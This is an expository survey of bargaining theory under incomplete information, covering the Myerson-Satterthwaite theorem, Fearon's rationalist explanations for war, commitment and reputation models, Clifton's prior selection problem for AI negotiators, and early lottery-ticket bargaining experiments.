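The revelation principle means that we need not search through every other procedure, including those with several rounds of offers, to find out whether one would do better. It holds that for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism with the same outcomes in which the agents only report their types. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several researchers independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

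The proof uses an imaginary mediator who knows the equilibrium strategies. The mediator privately asks each agent for its type, works out what agents of those types would have done in the original game, including any bluffs, and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as a different type would, which is impossible because its strategy was already its best one. So if no mechanism in which agents do best by being honest can achieve an outcome, haggling can't achieve it either.

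### Extending the Nash solution

When agents have types, a deal specifies an outcome for every pair of types, and each agent judges the deal by the expected payoff for its own type. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's product to this setting by, in effect, treating each type as a separate bargainer. When types are independent, their solution maximises the product of all the types' expected gains, each raised to the power of that type's probability.

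Harsanyi and Selten defined a specific bargaining game and considered only the payoffs from its "strict" equilibria, which have special stability properties, and mixtures of these. Myerson pointed out in 1979 that one could maximise their generalised Nash product over all incentive-compatible mechanisms. But Harsanyi and Selten's axioms still depend on types being independent, and under their product, a gain to one type of an agent is a reason to take something from another type of the same agent.

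Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, used three different axioms. One, random dictatorship, starts from the mechanism each agent would choose if it could dictate terms. Roughly, if tossing a coin between these two mechanisms is efficient, the result should count as a solution. An extension axiom, related to Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, carries this over to other problems. The third concerns how the solution may depend on the probabilities of types.

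Myerson's solution is efficient and equitable when measured in "virtual utility" instead of the agents' own utilities. Virtual utility adjusts a type's payoff when other types are tempted to imitate it. For example, if low-cost sellers are tempted to pose as a high-cost seller, the high-cost seller's costs are counted as higher than they are, which makes him trade less often. Myerson also gave up uniqueness, because his axioms pick out a set that may contain more than one solution.

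de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, compare the two approaches in a case where honesty isn't a problem, because everyone will eventually see both types. A laptop manufacturer knows whether it will have old or new components, and a chip supplier knows whether it will have an old or a new chip. All four combinations are equally likely. The manufacturer's utility is the money it receives, and the supplier's is the square root of its money, so the supplier is risk-averse. The table shows the profit and the supplier's payment, in millions of dollars. The manufacturer keeps the rest.

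| | Old components, old chip | Old components, new chip | New components, old chip | New components, new chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 12 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Nash solution in each case separately | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Harsanyi-Selten solution | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Myerson solution | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Under all three contracts the manufacturer expects $8 million, whichever components it has. Applying the Nash solution case by case is inefficient, because the supplier bears a risk that the manufacturer could take on at no loss to itself. Myerson's solution removes this risk by paying each type of supplier the average of what it would get case by case. Harsanyi and Selten's solution also removes the risk but pays the same for either chip. A supplier with a new chip would prefer even the risky contract, under which it gets 4 or 5, to Harsanyi and Selten's.

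### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson's object with two possible values left open whether full efficiency fails only because of the numbers chosen. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that the failure is general under these assumptions:

- One seller has one indivisible object, which is worth s to him, and one buyer values it at b.
- Each agent knows its own value and has only probabilities for the other's. The two values are independent.
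- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout. The two intervals overlap, so neither agent can be sure before they bargain that trade is worthwhile.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, and their utility is the value of the object, if they have it, plus their money.
- Either agent can refuse to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose.
- Nobody else contributes money.

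Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an ex post efficient equilibrium, meaning one in which the object changes hands whenever b is greater than s and the seller keeps it whenever s is greater than b.

The revelation principle lets us consider only honest mechanisms. Suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each agent, and compare a buyer who values the object at 0.61 with one who values it at 0.60. The first can imitate the second, and would then gain 0.01 more than the second buyer each time she got the object. To keep her honest, the mechanism must leave her at least that much better off than the second buyer. Repeating the comparison from 0 upward shows that a buyer's expected payoff must rise with her value at a rate equal to her chance of getting the object.

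In an efficient mechanism, a buyer with value b gets the object whenever the seller's value s is below b, which has probability b. Her expected payoff must therefore be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together, the two need an average of at least 1/3 to be willing to take part and tell the truth, but efficient trade produces an average gain of only 1/6.

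In *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) prove the general case by starting with a mediator who subsidises trade. Whenever b exceeds s, the buyer pays the mediator s and the mediator pays the seller b. Each agent gains b − s, so neither can gain by lying, but the mediator loses b − s on every sale. The comparison between neighbouring types fixes how fast payoffs must rise, so any other honest and efficient mechanism gives the agents the same expected payoffs minus a fixed entry fee. The remaining question is whether entry fees can cover the mediator's losses.

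No fee can exceed what the worst-placed type of each agent expects to gain. Let H be the seller's highest possible value and L the buyer's lowest. Then the two fees together can raise, on average, no more than the average of

max(b − H, 0) + max(L − s, 0).

Because of the overlap, H is greater than L. If both terms are positive, their sum is (b − s) − (H − L), which is less than b − s. If only one is positive, it is at most b − s. If b and s both lie between L and H, both terms are zero, but the mediator still loses b − s whenever b is greater than s. The fees never exceed the loss and sometimes fall short of it, so on average they can't cover it.

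The theorem already covers agents and mediators who act at random. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a mechanism by the probability of trade for each pair of reports, which can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent who refuses some offers at random is playing a strategy in some bargaining game, and the theorem applies to the equilibria of all such games. Random refusals can help keep agents honest, as in Myerson's example, but they cannot restore full efficiency, because each refusal of a worthwhile deal is a loss. Ausubel and colleagues add that the result extends to negotiations that take time. If both agents discount the future at the same rate, a delayed deal is equivalent to an immediate deal that happens with lower probability.

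### How much must be lost

When all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, we can calculate the smallest possible loss. Suppose a buyer with value b trades with a seller with value s. Every buyer with a higher value could imitate this one, so the trade adds 1 − b to the average payoff that buyers must receive. Similarly, it adds s to the average payoff that sellers must receive. The trade creates a gain of b − s and requires payoffs of 1 − (b − s), so the gain covers the payoffs only if b − s is at least 1/2. Trades with a larger gap can subsidise trades with a smaller one, as long as the gap averages at least 1/2 across all completed trades.

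Under full efficiency the average gap is only 1/3. The best mechanism raises it by excluding the least valuable trades. If the agents trade only when the gap is at least g, the average gap is (1 + 2g)/3, which reaches 1/2 at g = 1/4. They then trade with probability 9/32 and gain 1/2 on average from each trade, so the expected gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the 1/6 expected under full efficiency.

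| Arrangement | When they trade | Probability of trade | Expected total gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency (impossible) | b above s | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible mechanism | b above s by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s below 1/2 and b above it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | b above s by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

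The fixed price is crude, but nobody needs to know the odds to use it. The broker does worst because he earns his profit by restricting trade, and he keeps half of the gain in the last row. Other distributions of values would give different percentages. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that some fixed price always captures at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

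A simpler game can achieve the best feasible result without a mediator who calculates probabilities. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. With values uniform on 0 to 1, one equilibrium has a seller with value s ask for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offer 2b/3 + 1/12. They then trade exactly when b − s is at least 1/4, which gives an expected gain from trade of 9/64.

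Suppose the object is worth 0.3 to the seller. If he asked for exactly 0.3, he would lose almost nothing by asking slightly more, because he would risk only sales on which he barely profits. As he raises his price, the sales he risks become more profitable, and at 0.45 the risk of losing a sale just offsets the gain from a better price on the others. A buyer who values the object at 0.6 would offer about 0.48, and they would trade at about 0.47. A buyer who values it at 0.5 would offer only about 0.42, so they would not trade, even though trading would have produced a total gain of 0.2.

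The agents could instead play a fixed-price equilibrium, in which each names 1/2 if that price is acceptable and an impossible price if it is not. They would then get only 1/8.

The linear equilibrium also requires agents to give up gains they know about. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, with probability 7/32, the sealed offers reveal a positive gain of less than 1/4. Both agents then know that a deal would benefit them, but the rules don't allow one. If they expected to reopen talks, they would have less reason to make generous offers. Without a commitment to stop, they may keep negotiating, and some of the loss will take the form of delay. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studied this kind of bargaining, in which agents who are unsure whether trade is desirable must communicate some private information before they can agree.

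### Ways round the theorem

Each assumption of the theorem suggests a way to avoid its conclusion. The simplest way is to drop the assumption that the two ranges of possible values overlap. If a boat is worth at most $7,000 to its owner and at least $8,000 to the buyer, they can agree on $7,500 without revealing their values. The price doesn't depend on their reports, so neither can gain by lying. In the general proof, L would exceed H, and the entry fees would cover the mediator's losses.

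Gaps in the possible values can also make efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is efficient here, because the only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. But full efficiency is lost if every value in between has even a tiny probability density.

Trade can fail even when both sides are certain it is worthwhile, if the seller's information also concerns what the object is worth to the buyer. Suppose a used car is worth s to its owner, who knows its condition, and 1.5s to the buyer, who doesn't, with s uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At any price P up to 1, owners sell only if s is below P. The average car on offer is worth P/2 to its owner and 0.75P to the buyer, so the buyer loses money on average. George Akerlof described this kind of market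 collapse in 1970. Ausubel and colleagues show that no other mechanism can produce any trade either, unless cars are worth at least twice as much to buyers as to their owners.

Agents with many things to trade can bargain over them together. In an example from *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016), each of Alice's rugs is worth 0 or 8 to her and 2 or 10 to Bob. These are Myerson's figures divided by ten, and with one rug the best mechanism again lets a weak and a strong agent trade only 5/6 of the time. Suppose instead that there are four rugs and each of the four possible pairs of values occurs exactly once, in an unknown order. Alice and Bob then know that the total gain from trade is 14, but not which three rugs should change hands.

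If they bargain over each rug separately, no equilibrium is efficient, because Alice will hold out for more than 2 on the rugs she doesn't want. If they can name a price for every combination, every equilibrium is efficient. For example, Alice can offer Bob the two rugs that are worth 0 to her, plus whichever one of the other two he chooses, for 15. Bob will choose the one he values at 10, which gives him rugs worth 22 to him, and both gain 7. If he took the other one, his three rugs would be worth only 14 to him. Alice doesn't need to find out which rugs Bob likes, because he does best by choosing the right one himself.

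The result depends on the agents knowing the total gain. With many independent items, the law of large numbers makes the total nearly certain, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why strikes are so rare. But when the total is only approximately known, there are again inefficient equilibria, in which agents draw extreme conclusions from unexpected offers. Jackson and colleagues rule these out by assuming that agents occasionally make small mistakes. The law of large numbers also doesn't help when there are only a few items. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines two agents negotiating over two assets, the smallest extension of the Myerson-Satterthwaite setting.

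Another solution is a contract whose terms depend on facts that will become verifiable later. The laptop manufacturer and the chip supplier don't have to believe each other's claims, because the contract can name a payment for each combination of parts and they will see the parts when production starts. De Clippel and colleagues also ask which contract such agents would reach. In their game, both agents propose contracts, and then each decides whether to insist on its own. If neither insists, a coin toss decides between the proposals. If one insists, they probably agree on its terms, but the deal may fail. If both insist, they get nothing. As the risk of failure when only one insists shrinks to zero, the efficient outcomes in which neither insists approach Myerson's solution rather than Harsanyi and Selten's, under fairly mild conditions.

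Contingent contracts are no use for facts that stay private, because a court can't check them. For example, a court can check whether a chip is new, but not how much a buyer would have enjoyed a boat.

A subsidy can also restore efficiency, but it may have to be large. With uniform values, Myerson and Satterthwaite put the minimum at 1/6, which equals the average gain from the trade itself. The agents could fund it themselves if they committed before learning their own values. In the generous mediator's scheme, each initially expects to gain 1/6, so each could pay an entry fee of 1/12 and still expect to gain 1/12. But once they know their values, a buyer with b below about 0.41 expects to gain less than the fee and will withdraw, just as the farmer had reason not to share his harvest once he learned that the storm would miss him.

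The theorem can also fail without any special contract. Ausubel and colleagues cite work showing that efficient trade may be possible when the agents' values are correlated. In markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders, so doubling the number on each side cuts it to about a quarter. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that utility from money adds to utility from the object. In a later version, they find that two agents can trade efficiently if the agents are risk-averse enough or if wealth has a large enough effect on their willingness to trade, and argue that realistic figures can meet these conditions.

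### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) applied similar ideas to the puzzle of why states fight. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree on its eventual division without fighting. If state A would beat state B with probability p, and A and B would lose c₁ and c₂ by fighting, as fractions of what is at stake, then risk-neutral states both prefer any peaceful settlement that gives A a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. For example, if two equally strong states dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting, each expects $30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

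This holds only if they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but doubts that it often does, since states can pay each other, link issues or draw lots. He finds two other explanations more convincing.

One explanation for war is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose states A and B dispute $100. A can take any share, and B must then accept or fight. Each would have an even chance of winning the whole $100 in a war. War would cost A $20 and B either $5 or $40, with equal chances, and only B knows which. If A takes $55, B will accept either way. If A takes $90, B will accept only if its costs are high, but A can expect $60 on average, which is half of $90 plus half of the $30 it expects from war. Because $60 is more than $55, A takes $90, and half the time there is a war. Powell (2006)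 describes such problems as a trade-off between risk and return, since a more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the state that makes it.

B could try to prevent the war by announcing that its costs are low, but it would make the same announcement if they were high, so A ignores it. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is more believable if a state has to give something up to make it. But the most convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, can raise the risk of war.

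The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not make this war unavoidable. Both states know that an even split is better than fighting, whatever B's costs are, so a rule of always splitting evenly would keep the peace. War occurs because A can demand more and has no reason to limit itself to half.

An even split may no longer work if private information concerns who would win. Suppose B knows whether A's chance of victory is 20 or 80 per cent, while A thinks the two equally likely, and war would cost each side $10. A expects $40 from fighting and won't settle for less. But if B knows that A's chance is 20 per cent, it will concede at most $30. Basing the settlement on B's report would not help, because B would always report 20 per cent. As with the used cars, both sides know that a deal would benefit them, but no procedure can guarantee one.

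In Fearon's example, the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but states rarely reveal such knowledge, because an enemy could use it to prepare. Fearon follows Harsanyi in holding that perfectly rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds. He accepts that war is so complex that analysts with the same facts might still disagree, but he classes this as bounded rationality and leaves it out of his theory.

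His other explanation, the commitment problem, requires no private information. Suppose two states divide $100 this year and $100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both sums. War costs each side $10. State A would win with probability 80 per cent this year but only 30 per cent next year, because B is growing stronger. If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × $200 − $10 = $150. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year B will expect $60 from war, so it will concede no more than $40. Peace therefore gives A at most $140, so A attacks. Both states would do better if B gave A this year's $100 and $60 of next year's, since B would keep $40 instead of the $30 it expects from war this year. But A knows that once B is strong, it will prefer fighting to paying.

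## Stubbornness and differing beliefs about the other side, 1956 to 2020

In Fearon's example of a rising state, war breaks out because the rising state, B, cannot commit to compensating A later. But the ability to commit can also prevent deals, because two bargainers who know exactly what an agreement is worth to each other may both try to get more by making themselves unable to accept less.

### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

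In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how two bargainers divide a gain when both know the range of prices they would accept. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to its only buyer, and the seller would take anything over $15,000. At any price in between, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. Each concedes only if he expects the other to hold out, so the price depends on what each expects the other to expect.

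Schelling's buyer can settle the price by making his own position worse. He bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, including the lost bet, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller must therefore take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer doesn't need to bluff, because the bet has made his claim true. Schelling saw the same tactic in ordinary negotiations. Union leaders may stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted less than $2 an hour. A government may negotiate under a law that limits what it can concede, when its legislature won't meet in time to change that law.

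A commitment of this kind works only if the other side can see it and can't undo it. The seller may be able to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell the house for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing from the bet.

The seller can also commit himself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever first names a price with these words gets it. But suppose the two bargain by letter, and the words bind as soon as the writer signs. The buyer may commit to $16,000 while the seller's commitment to $19,000 is in the post. The sale then fails, although neither misjudged what the house was worth to the other. Anyone known to be unreachable has an advantage, since no letter can stop him from committing himself.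 Schelling pointed out that awareness of the danger may also deter people from committing themselves at all. Programs that can read each other's code may face a similar race to commit.

### Demanding 60 out of 100

A simple demand game shows how often such clashes might occur. Two players divide 100, and each either demands 60 or makes a modest demand. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

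| | Demands 60 | Is modest |
|---|---|---|
| **Demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Is modest** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If one player is sure to demand 60, the other does best by making a modest demand, and the reverse is also true. So the game has two equilibria without conflict, one favouring each player. But if nothing distinguishes the players, neither has a reason to expect the equilibrium that favours the other.

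In a symmetric equilibrium, both players demand 60 with the same probability p. Demanding 60 yields 60(1 − p) on average, and being modest yields 40p + 50(1 − p). A player will choose at random only if these are equal, which requires p = 1/5. Both then demand 60 one time in 25. Each player expects 48, which is 2 less than an equal split would give, because both have the option of demanding more.

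Larger demands make matters much worse. If the aggressive demand is A instead of 60, and a modest player who meets it gets 100 − A, the same calculation gives p = (A − 50)/50.

| Aggressive demand | Probability that each makes it | Probability of conflict | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

These figures assume that conflict leaves both players with nothing, and that each player is right about how often the other is aggressive. If both think the chance that the other is aggressive is one in ten instead of one in five, each expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from being modest, so both demand 60 and get nothing.

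Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, writes that Alvin Roth used mixed equilibria like this one in 1985 to explain why bargainers who know each other's payoffs sometimes fail to agree. In Roth's account, the bargainers focus on two plausible divisions, and each randomises between them. One objection is that real negotiators rarely choose their demands at random.

### Commitments that may fail to hold

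The same odds can arise without any coin tosses if players do not know how firm their commitments will turn out to be. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalizes Schelling's idea this way. Two players announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Crawford first let this loss take any value in a range, but the mathematics became intractable, so he assumed that backing down would be either easy or prohibitively damaging.

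In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) analysed a simplified version. If both players back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of whatever is left over. Suppose each player has a one in five chance of facing a prohibitive penalty for backing down, and otherwise faces none. In one equilibrium both demand 60. If both face the penalty, they get nothing. If only one does, that player gets 60 and the other 40. If neither does, each gets the 40 on offer and half of the remaining 20, for a total of 50. These are the payoffs of the demand game, and conflict again occurs one time in 25.

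Both players would avoid the risk by demanding 50, but this is not an equilibrium because either could expect more by demanding 60. If only he is stuck, which happens 16 per cent of the time, he gets 60. If only the other is stuck, he gets 50, and if neither is, he gets 55. He gets nothing only when both are stuck, which happens 4 per cent of the time, so he expects 52.8. Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict if the chance of being stuck is below one half. When commitments are more likely to hold, a clash is more dangerous and peaceful equilibria can exist, but conflict remains possible because an equilibrium with incompatible demands exists whatever the chance of being stuck.

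This result depends on the costs of backing down being all or nothing and on how much each side knows. Dutta also considers costs that can take intermediate values and that both players observe almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. For instance, two leaders might make public demands and then watch opinion polls to see how much each would suffer by retreating. In this case, a larger demand leaves the opponent with less to gain from conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stand firm. If both leaders are sure to face the same cost, this effect is strong enough to rule out disagreement in equilibrium.

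### Rubinstein's benchmark

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which players can keep making offers indefinitely after a refusal. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she makes a proposal in the next round, and they continue to take turns until one of them accepts. Each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff, multiplying it by δ₁ for player 1 and by δ₂ for player 2, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1.

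Suppose player 1 keeps a share x whenever he proposes, and player 2 keeps y whenever she does. Player 2 could refuse and get y in the next round, so she accepts δ₂y now and nothing less, and player 1 has no reason to offer more. Hence 1 − x = δ₂y. The same reasoning with the players reversed gives 1 − y = δ₁x, and solving the two equations yields

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If each round of delay reduces the value of both players' shares by 10 per cent, player 1 keeps about 53 out of 100 and player 2 accepts 47 at once. If player 2's share instead loses 20 per cent per round while player 1's still loses 10, player 1 keeps about 71. When the players are equally patient, the division approaches an equal split as the loss per round shrinks.

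Player 1 never makes an offer that player 2 will refuse, because he can offer her what she would get by waiting and keep the value that the delay would have destroyed. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which neither player relies on threats they would be foolish to carry out. Crawford calls the uniqueness fragile. It also requires each player to know exactly how impatient the other is and to have no doubt that the other reasons in the same way.

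### Posing as stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, reduced that confidence. In their model, there is a small probability that each player is irrational, always demanding the same share and never accepting less. A rational player can then pretend to be irrational, hoping the other will give in. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the result to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit.

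Suppose both players have demanded 60, so either can end the dispute by accepting 40. Delay reduces the value of any deal by 1 per cent a day, and each player thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other is irrational. By waiting another day, a rational player loses about 0.4, which is 1 per cent of 40, but gains 20 if the other gives in. The player is therefore indifferent between waiting and accepting 40 if the other gives in with a probability of 2 per cent a day. In equilibrium, each rational player randomises when to concede so that the other faces this rate.

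The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is that he is irrational. By about day 230, every rational player has conceded. One player gives in after about 25 days on average. But each is willing to concede at the start, so each expects to get only 40, and delay destroys a fifth of the total.

Making irrationality rarer would not help in this symmetric case. Even if the chance were one in a million, rational players would concede at the same daily rate, and the dispute could last longer. Having a choice of demands does help. Suppose some irrational types demand 55 and player 1 poses as one of them, while player 2 still demands 60. Player 2 can now get 45 by conceding, so she loses more by waiting and can gain only 15 from it. To keep her willing to wait, player 1 must concede at a rate of 3 per cent a day, while she needs to concede at only about 2.7 per cent.

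Player 1's reputation therefore grows faster, because his failure to concede is stronger evidence that he never will. Player 2 can make up for this only by sometimes giving in immediately, about 40 per cent of the time in this example. Player 1 then expects 46 and player 2 expects 45, so both do better than when each demanded 60. If the chance of irrationality were one in a billion, player 2 would give in immediately about 90 per cent of the time.

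Because the more moderate demand has an advantage, delay disappears in Abreu and Gul's model as the probability of irrationality goes to zero. In that limit, if the possible irrational demands are varied enough, the players' payoffs are inversely proportional to their impatience. A player who loses 1 per cent a day by waiting gets three times as much as one who loses 3 per cent. The result no longer depends on who makes offers and when, as long as both players can make them frequently.

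Time can also help players who are openly trying to commit themselves. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models players who, when their demands clash, can either back down, with a penalty that rises with the amount they concede, or hold firm and try again in the next period. A more extreme demand leaves the opponent less room to back down and encourages them to hold firm. If the players never accept a delay when both could gain by renegotiating, they agree immediately. As the penalties for backing down become prohibitively large, their agreement approaches a weighted egalitarian rule whose weights depend on the players' patience and how their penalties compare.

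Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studied two players who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can commit to a demand at a small cost, and if neither does, they repeat their most recent division. With one period, a player who commits at all will demand everything. With many periods, a player who gives way sets a precedent that leaves them with less later, so the threat of resistance can discourage greedy demands. Pei found equilibria in which patient players each commit to half in almost every period. But once one player has everything, there is also an equilibrium in which both keep demanding everything and destroy nearly all of the surplus.

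A stubborn player is especially harmful when everyone must consent, as two bargainers always must. For larger groups in which commitments may fail, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* reports that an inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity, but that every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. This is presumably because a majority can leave a stubborn member out of the deal.

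### When both sides are optimistic

Abreu and Gul's players have a common prior, as in Harsanyi's model, so they agree about the probability that each is irrational. Real bargainers may start from different beliefs. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, examined a theory that many considered an alternative justification for the Nash solution. He showed that its conclusions could change drastically if the two sides perceived the losses from disagreement even slightly differently, depending on whether they were optimistic.

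In 2003 Muhamet Yildiz showed that optimism often does not prevent agreement, even though two people who each expect to win would seem unwilling to settle for half. In his model, chance determines who makes the next offer, and the players may disagree about the odds. Each knows what the other believes and thinks the other is mistaken.

Suppose two players are dividing a fund of 100 that shrinks by 10 per cent a day. Whoever makes the offer on the final day can take everything that is left. Each player is certain that he will make every offer from tomorrow onwards. With one day to go, each expects 90 by waiting. No division of 100 gives both of them that much, so they wait, and one of them ends up with nothing. They also wait with six days to go, because each then expects about 53 from the final day.

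With seven days to go, each player expects only 48 from waiting for the final day, so they can agree at once. With more time they still agree, but for a different reason. Each is sure he will make tomorrow's offer, but he also knows the other will then be just as optimistic about the following day and will refuse a low offer. The right to make an offer is therefore worth only about 53 out of 100, as in Rubinstein's model. Because the fund shrinks by tomorrow, each player expects about 47 from waiting a day, and 100 is enough to give both that much.

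Yildiz proved a general version of this result. If players will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. An opponent who will still be optimistic later will accept only a large share then, so players can hope to gain less by waiting to make an offer.

Delay becomes more likely when each player expects events to prove him right. Suppose a court in the same dispute will announce tomorrow which player may make all later offers, and each is 90 per cent sure the court will choose him. The chosen player will be able to take the entire remaining 90, so each values waiting at 81 and they do not settle today. Without the announcement, if each were still 90 per cent sure of making each future offer, waiting would be worth about 47 to each and they would settle.

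In a second paper (2004), Yildiz let players revise their beliefs gradually as they saw who got to make offers. He found that they reach a deal on a date they could have predicted from the start. If they are very patient, that date may be far off, because each is willing to wait for experience to persuade the other. If they learn slowly enough relative to their patience, they settle immediately. So the prospect of informative news may be a bigger obstacle to an early deal than the other side's overconfidence.

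### Agreeing on a model of the game

Yildiz's players disagree only about how likely each of them is to make an offer, and each understands the other's beliefs. In 2020, Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, described a broader difficulty that he called the prior selection problem. Agents may start from such different assumptions about their situation that they fail to reach a deal. Separate developers could build AI systems that all reason well but model the same negotiation differently.

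*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) illustrates the problem using Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or to yield. Each would like to dare while the other yields, but both suffer if both dare. The two agents in the example have slightly different estimates of one of the payoffs, perhaps because they analysed the same data in different ways. Each looks for the equilibrium with the larger total payoff and plays its own part in it, so it dares if its estimate favours the equilibrium in which it dares. A quarter of the time, this leads both agents to dare. Each does what it thinks is best for the pair, and neither is trying to exploit the other.

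Under Clifton's proposed remedy, the agents agree on a model before they play. They report their estimated payoffs to each other, average them, and play the equilibrium with the larger total payoff in the averaged game. Since both use the same numbers, they choose the same equilibrium.

Each agent can manipulate this step by misreporting its estimate. Suppose agent 1 dares and agent 2 yields if the average is positive, and the reverse if it is negative. If their actual estimates are 0.1 and −0.3, the average is −0.1 and agent 1 should yield. But if agent 1 reports 0.5, the average becomes 0.1 and agent 2 must yield. Agent 2 has the same incentive to exaggerate in the other direction.

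To discourage lying, Clifton's agents refuse to combine reports that are too far apart and play according to their own estimates instead, so an agent that exaggerates too much risks a collision. But honest estimates can also be far apart, so the rule blocks some honest attempts to agree, and in equilibrium the agents sometimes fail to settle on a common model. Similarly, Myerson's mediator had to prevent some worthwhile trades to keep buyers and sellers honest. Clifton chose the cut-off for his simulation by trial and error, and suggests that training could find a better one. The problem would be smaller if agents could verify parts of each other's models.

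Agents who sincerely adopt a common model can still end up in conflict. They may agree on a game in which war happens in equilibrium, for the reasons Fearon gave. They may also share a mistake, as in Clifton's example of two agents who underestimate the chance of false alarms and therefore put nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers. Agents who agree about all the facts may still disagree about which outcome is fair.

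Clifton also warns that an AI system trained to write down explicit payoffs and maximise them in negotiations might start doing so elsewhere, which many AI safety researchers consider dangerous. The procedure also does not entirely remove the original problem. The developers must still decide whether to train their systems to use it and how far those systems should distort their reports. That decision is itself a game with many equilibria, and the developers may also start from different beliefs.

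## Tests with people and markets, from 1979 onward

People with different ideas of what is fair fail to reach a deal fairly often, even in laboratory experiments where both get nothing if they don't agree.

### Lottery tickets with unequal prizes

From 1979 Alvin Roth and his colleagues ran experiments in which two players bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which could differ between the players. In an experiment that Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1982, one player could win $20 and the other $5. If they did not agree in time, neither won anything.

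The tickets remove the need to measure how risk-averse each player is, which an experimenter cannot see. Each player can only win or not win, so if we set the utility of winning at 1 and not winning at 0, a player's expected utility is the chance of winning. The efficient deals then lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so both classic solutions give each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are.

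But 50 tickets are worth $10 on average to the player with the larger prize and $2.50 to the other. If the first player took 20 tickets and the second took 80, each share would be worth $4. In Roth and Michael Malouf's 1979 experiment, players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets equally, and pairs who knew both prizes moved towards equal money. When Roth and Murnighan varied what each player knew, the agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, presumably because that player gains from an appeal to equal money. Disagreements were more common when players were unsure what the other knew.

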